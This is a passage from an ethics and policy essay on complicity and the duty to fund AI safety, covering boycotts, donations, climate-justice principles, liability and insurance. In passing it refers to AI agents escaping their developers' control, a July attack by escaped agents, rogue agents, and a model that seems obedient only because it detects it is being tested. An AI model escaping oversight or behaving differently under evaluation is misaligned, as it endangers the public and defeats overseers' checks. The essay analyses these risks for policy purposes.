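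Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the contributor knew, how central the contribution was and whether the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. By these standards, a subscriber is complicit only slightly, if at all, while a corporation that helps a developer to design and test a dangerous system may be deeply complicit. Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and so helped the killers too. It was hard to decide whether the agencies should leave, because the refugees needed the food. A hospital that relies on a frontier model to read scans could offer a similar defence, unlike a firm that uses one to write slogans.

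Budolfson thinks that slack in supply chains is also a problem for claims of complicity, because a purchase does nothing to support a factory farm if none of the money reaches it. This is less of a problem for claims about AI, because subscribers usually pay the developer directly. A subscriber's $20 reaches the company whether or not it changes what the company does.

### Benefiting without contributing

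A patient might benefit from dangerous AI without buying it, for example if a charity gives her free medical advice from a frontier model. In his work on historical injustice, Daniel Butt argues that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong merely because they have benefited from it. He thinks a person who sincerely condemns the wrong should not be content to keep what she gained from it while its victims go without. If developers wrong the public by exposing everyone to a serious risk, Butt's argument suggests that the patient owes something too.

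Christian Barry and David Wiens reply that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to the victims only if taking or keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. For example, if a thief leaves your neighbour's bicycle in your garden as a present, you must return it, because your neighbour goes without it for as long as you keep it. But if an arsonist burns down a restaurant and its customers start coming to your café, you may keep the extra income, since giving it up would not undo the fire.

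Barry and Wiens's test is better suited to AI. The patient's free advice does not keep anyone in danger unless it helps to pay for or publicise the next dangerous system, in which case the objection is to her contribution as well as her benefit. She also has nobody obvious to repay, since she is exposed to the same risk as everyone else. Gratitude or fairness may give her good reason to donate to safety research, but that reason is much weaker than the bicycle owner's claim on you. A large customer that renews its contract every year is harder to excuse, because it benefits by paying for the work to continue.

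### The boycotts of 2026

QuitGPT was the best-known boycott of an AI company in 2026. Dozens of young left-leaning activists launched it in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to a fund supporting Donald Trump, and to the immigration service's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. The boycott was not about catastrophic risk. By mid-February, about 17,000 people had signed up.

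The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reported that Claude had passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that the count included people who had only pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott online.

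ChatGPT kept growing despite the boycott. In February it had over 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than nine million paying business users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By December the combined number of paying users had grown from about 59 million to over 100 million. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, and the bad publicity may have influenced OpenAI in ways that don't show up in sales figures. But within the year OpenAI had replaced any business it lost to the boycott many times over.

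On 9 September, Marcus (2026) called for a boycott on safety grounds in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, accusing the leading companies of knowingly doing something "incredibly dangerous without public consent". He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though Marcus worries little about extinction. His boycott would cover the whole industry, so it avoids a weakness of QuitGPT, many of whose supporters urged people to switch to another frontier developer. It is also much more demanding. ChatGPT's December figures show no sign of a mass departure.

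### Is it better to buy from a careful company?

A customer who is going to buy anyway may do better to choose the company most likely to contain its systems. If one developer's work creates half as much risk per dollar as another's, moving a subscription to it is an improvement, though not buying might be better still. But it is hard to tell which company is safer. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* reports that, in the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic declined to give unrestricted access to its systems while OpenAI signed a contract. That may be a good reason to prefer Anthropic on military questions. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause that February, which matters more to someone worried about losing control of AI.

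Switching can also speed up the race. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts after falling behind Anthropic by some measures. Anthropic has committed its growing income to enormous amounts of computing. So a customer can't assume that paying the more careful company will lead to more care. She should look for specific evidence, such as outside evaluations and delayed releases. She can also choose an older or smaller model if it would do the job, which adds less to the demand for the most advanced ones.

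### Contracts, laws and jobs

Large customers can ask developers for safety terms in their contracts. A bank that spends $10 million a year on a frontier model could insist on prompt notice if a model escapes, access to the results of outside audits, and the right to leave without penalty if the developer weakens its safeguards. These terms would cost the bank little and might protect it as well. Because the bank knowingly helps pay for dangerous work, it should accept some loss of business before giving up on them. If it runs its own agents, it must also limit what they can access.

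Buying power can also be used against safety. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI was worth $200 million, about the price of 830,000 Plus subscriptions for a year, and the Trump administration used its position as a customer to ask AI companies for more access to their technology. A government that buys frontier AI therefore needs safety terms that its departments cannot waive when they find them inconvenient.

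For ordinary users, supporting regulation is usually a better use of effort than giving up a chatbot. One voter is no more likely than one subscriber to change the outcome, but a law would bind every company, including those that would take on a boycotted rival's former customers. People don't have to stop using AI before supporting regulation, just as drivers don't have to sell their cars before asking for a lower speed limit. Interest in such campaigns is growing, and PauseAI received four times as many sign-ups after the reports of rogue agents in August and September, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

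Many people have little choice about using AI. A nurse whose hospital requires her to write her notes with it did not choose the supplier, and if she refuses, she may lose her job while the hospital still pays the supplier the same amount. The hospital is the customer, so the duty to question the supplier is mainly the hospital's. The nurse should still report dangerous faults, and she and her colleagues could ask their union to negotiate over which systems the hospital buys. But if a manager orders an employee to send an AI agent into a competitor's network, the break-in is still fully the employee's own act.

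## What do people and states that build no AI owe?

Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, outsiders need not make large sacrifices that developers must make. A mathematician who loves studying prime numbers need not give up that work for AI safety, but an engineer who loves her job at a frontier developer must resign if she would otherwise have to train a system she thinks may kill people.

Suppose the mathematician reads a developer's published argument that its containment will hold, and spots an error in it. Telling the company and a regulator would take her an evening. If she keeps quiet, she only allows whatever harm follows, so premise 3 is true of her. But an evening's work is a poor excuse for silence when people's lives may depend on it. Outsiders who only allow harm can still owe a good deal, as long as helping is easy and likely to work.

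It is often hard to tell what will work. If $1 billion of safety research lowered the chance that everyone dies by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths at $1,250 each, which is probably less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. If it lowered the chance by only a millionth of a percentage point, each expected death prevented would cost $12.5 million. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth. A donor who doubts that the research works may reasonably buy malaria nets instead, since positive duties usually leave people some choice about whom to help, but his doubts don't entitle him to spend the money on luxuries.

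### Outsiders with a stake

The donor in the original case had no tie to the company, but many people who think of themselves as outsiders do have one. Anyone who buys new shares in a frontier developer helps pay for its next model. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, though it supports the price at which the company can sell more. A teacher whose pension fund owns a small stake in an AI company can do little except ask how the fund votes. The fund's managers can and should vote against reckless directors.

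Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its funding of AI policy can't make it richer. This deals with the conflict of interest, but giving away the shares wouldn't excuse someone who had financed a reckless developer, because the developer would still have the money.

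Governments can also have a stake in AI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million. A subsidy for software that analyses hospital scans doesn't enable a catastrophe. But a state that pays for frontier training enables whatever the training leads to, as does a state that approves a data centre for a system it knows to be dangerous. A state that has failed to pass a law only allows the harm, although it may have a duty to prevent it.

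People can also stop being outsiders by lobbying. Someone who gets a working safety law repealed removes a barrier that others put up, much like the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net. Someone who persuades a governor to veto a safety bill stops others from setting up the net. Both do more than decline to help. Not every opponent of regulation is an enabler, though, because voters need honest arguments on both sides to judge a law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) criticises the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential dangers speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. He is taking part in honest debate, whereas a lobbyist who hides evidence of danger to protect an investment is not.

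### The state's duty to protect

Parents owe their own children more help than strangers do, and a state has a similar standing duty to the people it governs. Because it forbids them to break into a data centre they fear, it owes them some other protection. A state also can't rely on Woollard's argument that a person may decline to help because her body is her own, since a state has no life of its own to lead. It does have to consider what taxpayers would lose.

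Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely mainly on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Under this right, states have a negative duty not to kill people arbitrarily and a positive duty to protect people from other threats. The right doesn't bind companies directly, so the state has to control developers.

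The positive duty requires due diligence, which means a state must make a serious effort to prevent harm it can foresee, but doesn't breach the duty just because the harm happens anyway. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, applies the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if they are years away. In a case against Australia, it considered the effects of sea-level rise over the next 10 to 15 years. A state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. The duty also covers threats that don't come from a person, so it would still apply if humans lost control of an AI system.

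For dangerous activities, due diligence includes licensing, supervision and laws that effectively deter people from putting lives at risk. The voluntary White House accord is unlikely to meet that standard.

The argument is weakest on uncertainty. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Few governments would accept that AI poses such a risk. Druzin and colleagues answer with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against grave and irreversible harm. But the Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage, and Druzin and colleagues themselves extend it to AI.

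Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to. If it only permits action, it could help a government defend an AI ban against a trade complaint, but it wouldn't oblige any government to pass a ban. Even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts a version of it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which supports Druzin and colleagues.

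### How far the climate opinion helps

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties. The opinion is authoritative guidance but isn't binding, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025). The court held that states must use due diligence to protect the climate, which includes regulating private companies. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* explains that this duty comes from customary law and human rights law as well as climate treaties. A state that fails to regulate emissions may therefore commit a wrong against other states. Three weeks earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had set out in more detail the laws that states must impose on companies, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private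 Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*.

If a state can be accountable to foreigners for emissions it failed to regulate, it can presumably be accountable to them for a dangerous AI system it failed to regulate. Blame might be easier to assign for AI, because warming results from everyone's combined emissions, whereas a system that escaped control might come from one company in one country.

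Before an accident, though, the comparison with climate change is weaker. Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations* reports that the court noted scientists can calculate each state's contribution to global emissions. No such measure exists for a state's contribution to AI risk, and experts disagree about how large the total risk is. The court could also draw on decades of climate treaties, but the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, doesn't specifically address human extinction. So a court that followed the climate opinion might well require states to investigate and supervise frontier developers, but it would need a further argument to require a ban.

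Most states have no frontier developer to supervise. Uruguay, for example, can't send inspectors into a laboratory in California, but it can attach conditions to any data centre built on its own land, support a treaty, and offer experts to help enforce it, none of which takes much money. States with no AI companies could also lead a request at the UN General Assembly for an International Court of Justice advisory opinion on AI, as small island states, which produce hardly any emissions, did on climate change.

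### Must others take up the slack?

Outsiders might complain that all this is the developers' job. The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks a duty to help others never requires more of a person than it would if everyone did their part. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests this view with two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each could easily save one, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that, on his view, Jane may save one child and leave the other to drown.

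Hardly anyone else would. Horton agrees that asking Jane to do John's share is unfair, but he thinks the strength of this objection depends on how much the extra help demands of her. When a second rescue is easy, the child's life clearly matters more than the unfairness.

Murphy's limit is especially awkward for AI because if everyone did their duty, developers wouldn't build systems that might kill people, and an outsider's fair share of preventing the danger would be nothing. Zofia Stemplowska raises the general problem. We plainly have a duty to help children orphaned by a murder, although they wouldn't need our help if the murderer had done his duty.

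Murphy could reply that we should work out fair shares from the current danger. Stemplowska has another objection to fixing shares in advance. Suppose ten adults each have a duty to save one of ten drowning children, and one adult easily saves all ten. The other nine no longer have to save anyone. So a person's duty depends on what remains to be done, and it can grow as well as shrink. She thinks unfairness between helpers isn't enough to excuse anyone from helping people in dire need.

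Anja Karnein separates what Jane owes the child from what John owes Jane. John has treated Jane unfairly and may have to compensate her, but that is no reason for her to leave the child in the water. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) reaches the same conclusion because people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failings either. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) concludes that people like John wrong both those they fail to rescue and those who have to do more as a result.

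Horton and Karnein would disagree about a foundation that could make everyone safer only by spending its whole endowment, because the companies refused to pay. Horton would count this unfairness as an extra reason not to spend it, and Karnein would not. Karnein's view is more convincing, because the size of the sacrifice already gives the foundation a reason not to make it, and the people in danger have no control over what the companies do. Developers also behave worse than John, because they create the danger, while he didn't push the children in. This strengthens outsiders' claim to be repaid, but it doesn't reduce the public's need for help.

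### What outsiders spend now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. Manifund, which runs a platform for public grants, gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, because it also counts an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

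| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn expected | Technical safety research, security, and bringing people into the field |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250m expected | Grants for resilience to AI, including defence against biological and cyber attacks |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | About $200m expected | Mostly grants that it recommends to large donors |
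| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly work on existential risk from AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | £60m | Planned public budget, by financial year |

The expected totals for the 13 funders on Manifund's list add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. This sum counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and several entries are guesses. Anthropic took in about that much every ten days in the third quarter.

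Public spending is lower where the figures are clear. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to give £60 million a year until 2029/30 to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies ways to make them safer. That is £240 million of the £2 billion the government has set aside for its AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In the United States, two federal agencies are offering universities about $1.5 million per project for research on understanding and controlling AI.

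The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023. It has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding the fund down. The fund doesn't show how much developers spend on safety in total, because they do most of that work themselves.

### Do donations subsidise developers?

Suppose a company ought to spend $50 million to find out whether its agents can escape. A foundation pays outside researchers $20 million to do some of this work, and the company cuts its own budget to $30 million. Nobody is safer, and the company has another $20 million to spend on computing. The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that people would neglect their duties if they could rely on others with "tenderer consciences" to step in. Finley replies that they would still be responsible for what they neglected, but admits that this may not remove the temptation.

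But if the company would have spent nothing on the tests, the foundation's $20 million does make people safer. So donors need to ask what the company would have done without their money. They should also look for work that a company can't credibly do for itself, such as investigating its own accidents. Staff at Coefficient Giving have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation of the July attack. If OpenAI had paid for that investigation, the public would have had less reason to trust the findings.

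A donation could also speed up a company's product development. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and it made chatbots much more useful. Better ways to control agents might make them easier to sell. Like the careful company that joins the race, a donor could add more risk than he removes. If he could foresee this, he has helped to enable the harm, so he can no longer say that he only allowed it.

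These are mainly reasons for donors to give differently. Donors can pay for independent inspections or for ways to check that countries keep to a treaty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier developers examine one another's security under independent supervision. Donors can also require a company that wants help with its safety research to match the grant and publish the results.

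Another option is to hire people away from the companies. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for founders of new safety organisations, and Coefficient thinks many employees of frontier developers could do more good by founding one. Hiring them away doesn't subsidise their old employers, although a company could become more reckless if its most careful staff left.

Donors should also check who else is funding AI safety work. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants are closer to a developer paying for its own safety work than to an outsider's donations. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

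Refusing to donate at all would make sense as a protest if it led developers to pay. But if they didn't, it would increase the danger to the public, including people who had no part in the companies' decisions. Someone who thinks every available grant would speed up the race should still look for other ways to help, such as campaigning for regulation. Governments face the same problem when they test a company's models at taxpayers' expense, but unlike a donor, they can pass a law requiring the company to pay.

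## Who should pay for making AI safe?

A law that makes companies pay for tests covers only part of the cost of safety. Researchers also need salaries and computing power to work out how to control advanced systems. Companies lose income when they delay or cancel a dangerous model. And somebody has to pay to repair any damage a system does.

Research, testing, delay and repair raise different questions about who should pay. A foundation can pay for research without anyone's permission, but an auditor can't test a model without access that only the developer can give. The cost of delay is lost revenue, which for OpenAI was whatever GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned if the company hadn't given up its October release. Repair costs money only if there is damage to repair, which may never happen.

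### Three principles from climate ethics

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about who should pay for climate change. In 1999, Henry Shue argued that the people who caused a problem should bear more of the cost of solving it, and so should the people with the most money. He thought both principles required the industrialised countries to pay first. *Climatic Justice and the Fair Distribution of Atmospheric Burdens* (Page 2011) separates three principles. Under the contribution principle, those who create a danger should pay to prevent or repair it. Under the beneficiary principle, those who gain from a dangerous activity should pay for its safety. Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources should pay, whoever caused the danger.

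The contribution principle is hard to apply to climate change, because some of the states that burned coal in the nineteenth century no longer exist, and governments at the time could not have known what burning it would do to the climate. These problems are smaller for AI, because the companies still exist and their chief executives warn publicly about the danger. But, as with states, it is easier to trace an accident to a company than to estimate beforehand how much each company adds to the risk.

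The contribution principle also leaves some costs with no one to pay them. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, calls these costs the Remainder. For climate change, they come from the emissions of people now dead, from natural changes in the climate, and from emissions that poor people need to live decently. AI could leave a similar remainder if a developer went bankrupt, or if nobody could find out who had trained a system. Caney would charge the Remainder to the wealthy, and charge more to those whose wealth came from endangering the climate. The wealthy may object that the Remainder is not their fault, but if they don't pay, poor people or the victims, who aren't at fault either, will have to.

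Caney also argues that people should pay for harm they could not have foreseen, but no more than they gained from the activity. A researcher who published a harmless-looking method in 2012 and gained nothing from it would therefore owe nothing, even if a dangerous system now depends on it.

Page thinks it is unfair to divide costs only by ability to pay, because that ignores how people behaved. Between 1900 and 2004, Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each of its present inhabitants, and Australia about 580. Yet Australia was slightly richer per person, so each Australian would pay more than each German. Similarly, a careful AI company would owe as much as an equally rich company that had let its agents escape.

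The beneficiary principle can apply to people who did nothing to cause the danger, but it is hard to measure what they gained. Page admits that nobody can cleanly separate a country's fossil fuel wealth from the rest of its wealth. A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions would struggle in the same way to work out how much of its profit came from the chatbot.

Of the three principles, the contribution principle is closest to the doctrine of doing and allowing. If Rachels was right that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, it is hard to see why producing a danger should by itself create a larger debt than failing to prevent one. We could still charge developers more to make them careful, but that is a different reason. The ability-to-pay principle requires only a positive duty to help, which Rachels and his opponents both accept. The beneficiary principle depends on the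 doctrine indirectly. In Butt's version, which Page discusses, the debt arises from an injustice, and the case that developers act unjustly relies partly on the claim that they do or risk doing harm.

Accepting the doctrine doesn't settle who should pay. A government could hold that nobody may build a dangerous system without an exceptionally good justification, and still fund safety research from general taxation because it wanted the work done quickly.

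### Dividing one budget

Suppose safety will cost $20 billion next year: $8 billion for research, $4 billion for tests and audits, and $8 billion for a fund to repair damage. The budget excludes income lost through delay because it isn't spending. Suppose also that developers account for 70% of the danger, suppliers for 15%, customers for 10%, and states that subsidise AI for 5%. These invented shares reflect the view that enabling harm is less serious than doing it.

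The four groups could gain very different amounts from AI. Chip makers earn large profits, while some developers still spend more than they earn. Suppose developers get 10% of the gains, suppliers 50%, customers 30% and states 10%. Suppose also that developers have $50 billion to spare, suppliers $300 billion, customers $450 billion and states $1.2 trillion. The table shows each group's bill in billions of dollars.

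| Who pays | Contribution | Benefit | Ability to pay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 14 | 2 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Customers | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| States | 1 | 2 | 12 | 0.8 |

Developers would pay 28 times as much under the contribution principle as under the ability-to-pay principle. The last column follows a method Page proposes for climate change. He uses ability to pay to exempt those who are too poor, contribution to set everyone else's share, and benefit to adjust the shares. Here, the adjustment doubles the weight of suppliers and customers, because they gain the most, then scales all the bills to total $20 billion. Page complains that other philosophers choose weights without explaining them, but anyone using his method must still decide how much a large benefit should add to a bill.

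Under the ability-to-pay principle, the states' share would come from taxpayers, who are among the people at risk. If states paid $12 billion of the $20 billion, the public would be paying for most of its own protection from a danger that private companies had created.

Different costs should be divided in different ways. The contribution principle is most convincing for testing a company's own models and repairing the damage they do, because we know which company is responsible. Companies that delay a dangerous system should bear the loss themselves, as Nozick's manufacturer does. Public money is better spent on research, especially on questions no company has much reason to study, such as how to check that other countries are keeping a treaty. Developers should help pay for this research too, since their work makes it urgent, but it shouldn't have to wait until everyone agrees on their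 shares.

### Whom experts hold responsible

The largest recent study of experts' views on this is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries for a Delphi study, with three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could change their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

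The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI with dangerous capabilities, and each rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for most. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought they were among the most vulnerable.

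The results for companies that supply computing power or data are less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe these suppliers' responsibility as comparatively low in one passage but as moderate to high in another. They also acknowledge that suppliers of data and of computing power have different responsibilities, which a single category hides.

These ratings support charging developers, but they do not show how much developers should pay. Nobody asked the experts who should pay. They had to give a single score that combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A government could score 5 because it can pass laws, and a developer because it builds the systems. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier developer, and 79% were from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for such a study may also be more worried than their colleagues.

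### Why lawsuits are not enough

Courts already apply something like the contribution principle when they make companies compensate their victims. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does has a financial reason to prevent it. But this reason is too weak when the harm could exceed the company's assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000. Being liable for $100,000 is no worse for him than being liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

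A catastrophe could cause far more harm than an AI company could pay for. Suppose a company has $100 billion and its system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to take into account only about a hundredth of the expected harm.

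Suppose a better containment system would halve the risk to 0.5%. That would prevent $50 billion in expected harm, but it would save the company only $500 million in expected liability. If the system cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

Shavell shows that the legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the containment system costs $800 million. Under strict liability, the company still won't buy it, because it would save the company only $500 million. But if courts treat the system as part of reasonable care under a negligence rule, buying it is worthwhile because it frees the company from the whole $1 billion of expected liability. However, a company that takes reasonable care then pays nothing for any harm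 its system still causes, so it may build a system that nobody should build.

If the harm is extinction, neither rule gives the company any financial reason for care.

### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, tries to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by making companies pay for catastrophic risk earlier. He begins with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for any resulting injuries even if they were careful. He thinks frontier AI should also count as an abnormally dangerous activity. In a negligence case, the victim would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one under current American law.

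He would then add punitive damages, which a court orders on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small harm connected with a much larger danger, the company would pay for the harm and for part of that danger. After the July attack, for example, a court could have made OpenAI pay Hugging Face's repair bill, plus an amount for the chance that agents that escape this way will one day do something far worse.

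The company in the example doesn't pay for $99 billion of the expected harm. In a simplified version of Weil's scheme, if it expects 20 small incidents linked to the same danger, it should pay about $5 billion in punitive damages for each. That could ruin the company, but a system that does $100 billion in expected harm is worth building only if it does at least that much good. If the company expects only a one in ten chance of a single small incident, the damages would have to be $990 billion, almost ten times what it owns. So the scheme works only if small incidents are likely to come first, which Weil accepts in his online summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He also worries that companies might learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, for example by blocking their agents from the internet during tests instead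 of making them obey. He would therefore make the damages depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent small incidents also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's scheme. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If an incident did $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. Weil thinks his scheme would probably need new legislation.

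*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI (2024)* adds that such awards would send companies a noisy signal, because juries would have to estimate the risk and companies would have to guess what juries might decide. Companies may also have few decisions to learn from. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, the vast majority of American injury claims end in settlement or dismissal, so courts establish few facts and set few precedents.

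Some of Weil's critics think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. He has a point about harms a company could pay for and survive, since the company often knows better than a regulator how to prevent them cheaply. His critics are right about extinction, because liability can deter it only through lawsuits over smaller accidents that may never happen.

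### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company could train or release a system only if an insurer would cover it at a price the company could afford. The decision would then also depend on the insurer, which would lose money if the company was too optimistic.

The government would have to make such insurance compulsory, because most of the premium would cover losses the company would never have had to pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures himself for $100,000 spends 70% of his premium on such losses. For the AI company, the proportion would be 99%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* explains that a compulsory premium spreads the expected loss over the years before an accident. It cites strong evidence from environmental cases that companies behave worse when they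 can't pay for the damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

But insurance can also make a company less careful. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to make customers more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a developer has cut its test servers off from the internet, but will find it much harder to check whether a model seems obedient only because it detects that it is being tested.

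No insurer could pay $10 trillion, and a fair premium for that much coverage would be $100 billion, which is everything the company owns. American nuclear power companies deal with a smaller version of this problem by sharing the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys about $500 million of insurance for each plant. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that, and Congress has to decide how to handle the rest.

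*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses (2024)* treats the nuclear scheme as a precedent for AI. The scheme gives each company a reason to watch the others, because it will help pay for their accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants. Frontier developers could do the same. However, if five of them contributed $20 billion each, they would cover only 1% of a $10 trillion loss, and capping their liability at that amount would leave the public to bear the rest.

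Governments could provide the remaining cover and charge developers premiums that rise with the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favors this over Weil's punitive damages if the government can price the risk accurately, because there would be fewer lawsuits and companies would know more clearly what to fix. But a government couldn't pay for an extinction either, so the premiums would work like a tax on risk, useful for giving companies a reason to reduce it.

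Insurers may also refuse to provide cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes how uncertainty about American injury law caused a panic among insurers in the 1980s. Manufacturers of vaccines and sports equipment, and even day-care providers, struggled to get or afford cover. For vaccines and day care, that was bad for the public. But if no insurer will cover an AI system that might kill millions of people, a rule that keeps the system switched off is working as it should.

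### What the law charges now

Current laws cost frontier developers very little compared with the possible harm. The largest fines are in the European Union. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

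California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its September rate of sales, OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has added an audit requirement, which makes companies pay some of the cost of checking.

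The American laws mostly punish companies for failing to publish or report things, not for creating danger. A developer that honestly disclosed a 1% chance of catastrophe would owe California nothing for the risk itself. Another Californian law, in effect since January 2026, may matter more after an accident. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. California's courts can therefore hold a developer liable without deciding whether it does what its agents do, although victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

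### What developers say they spend

It is hard to tell how much developers already pay for safety. The best-known commitment came in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to use it over four years to work out how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount, according to people familiar with its work.

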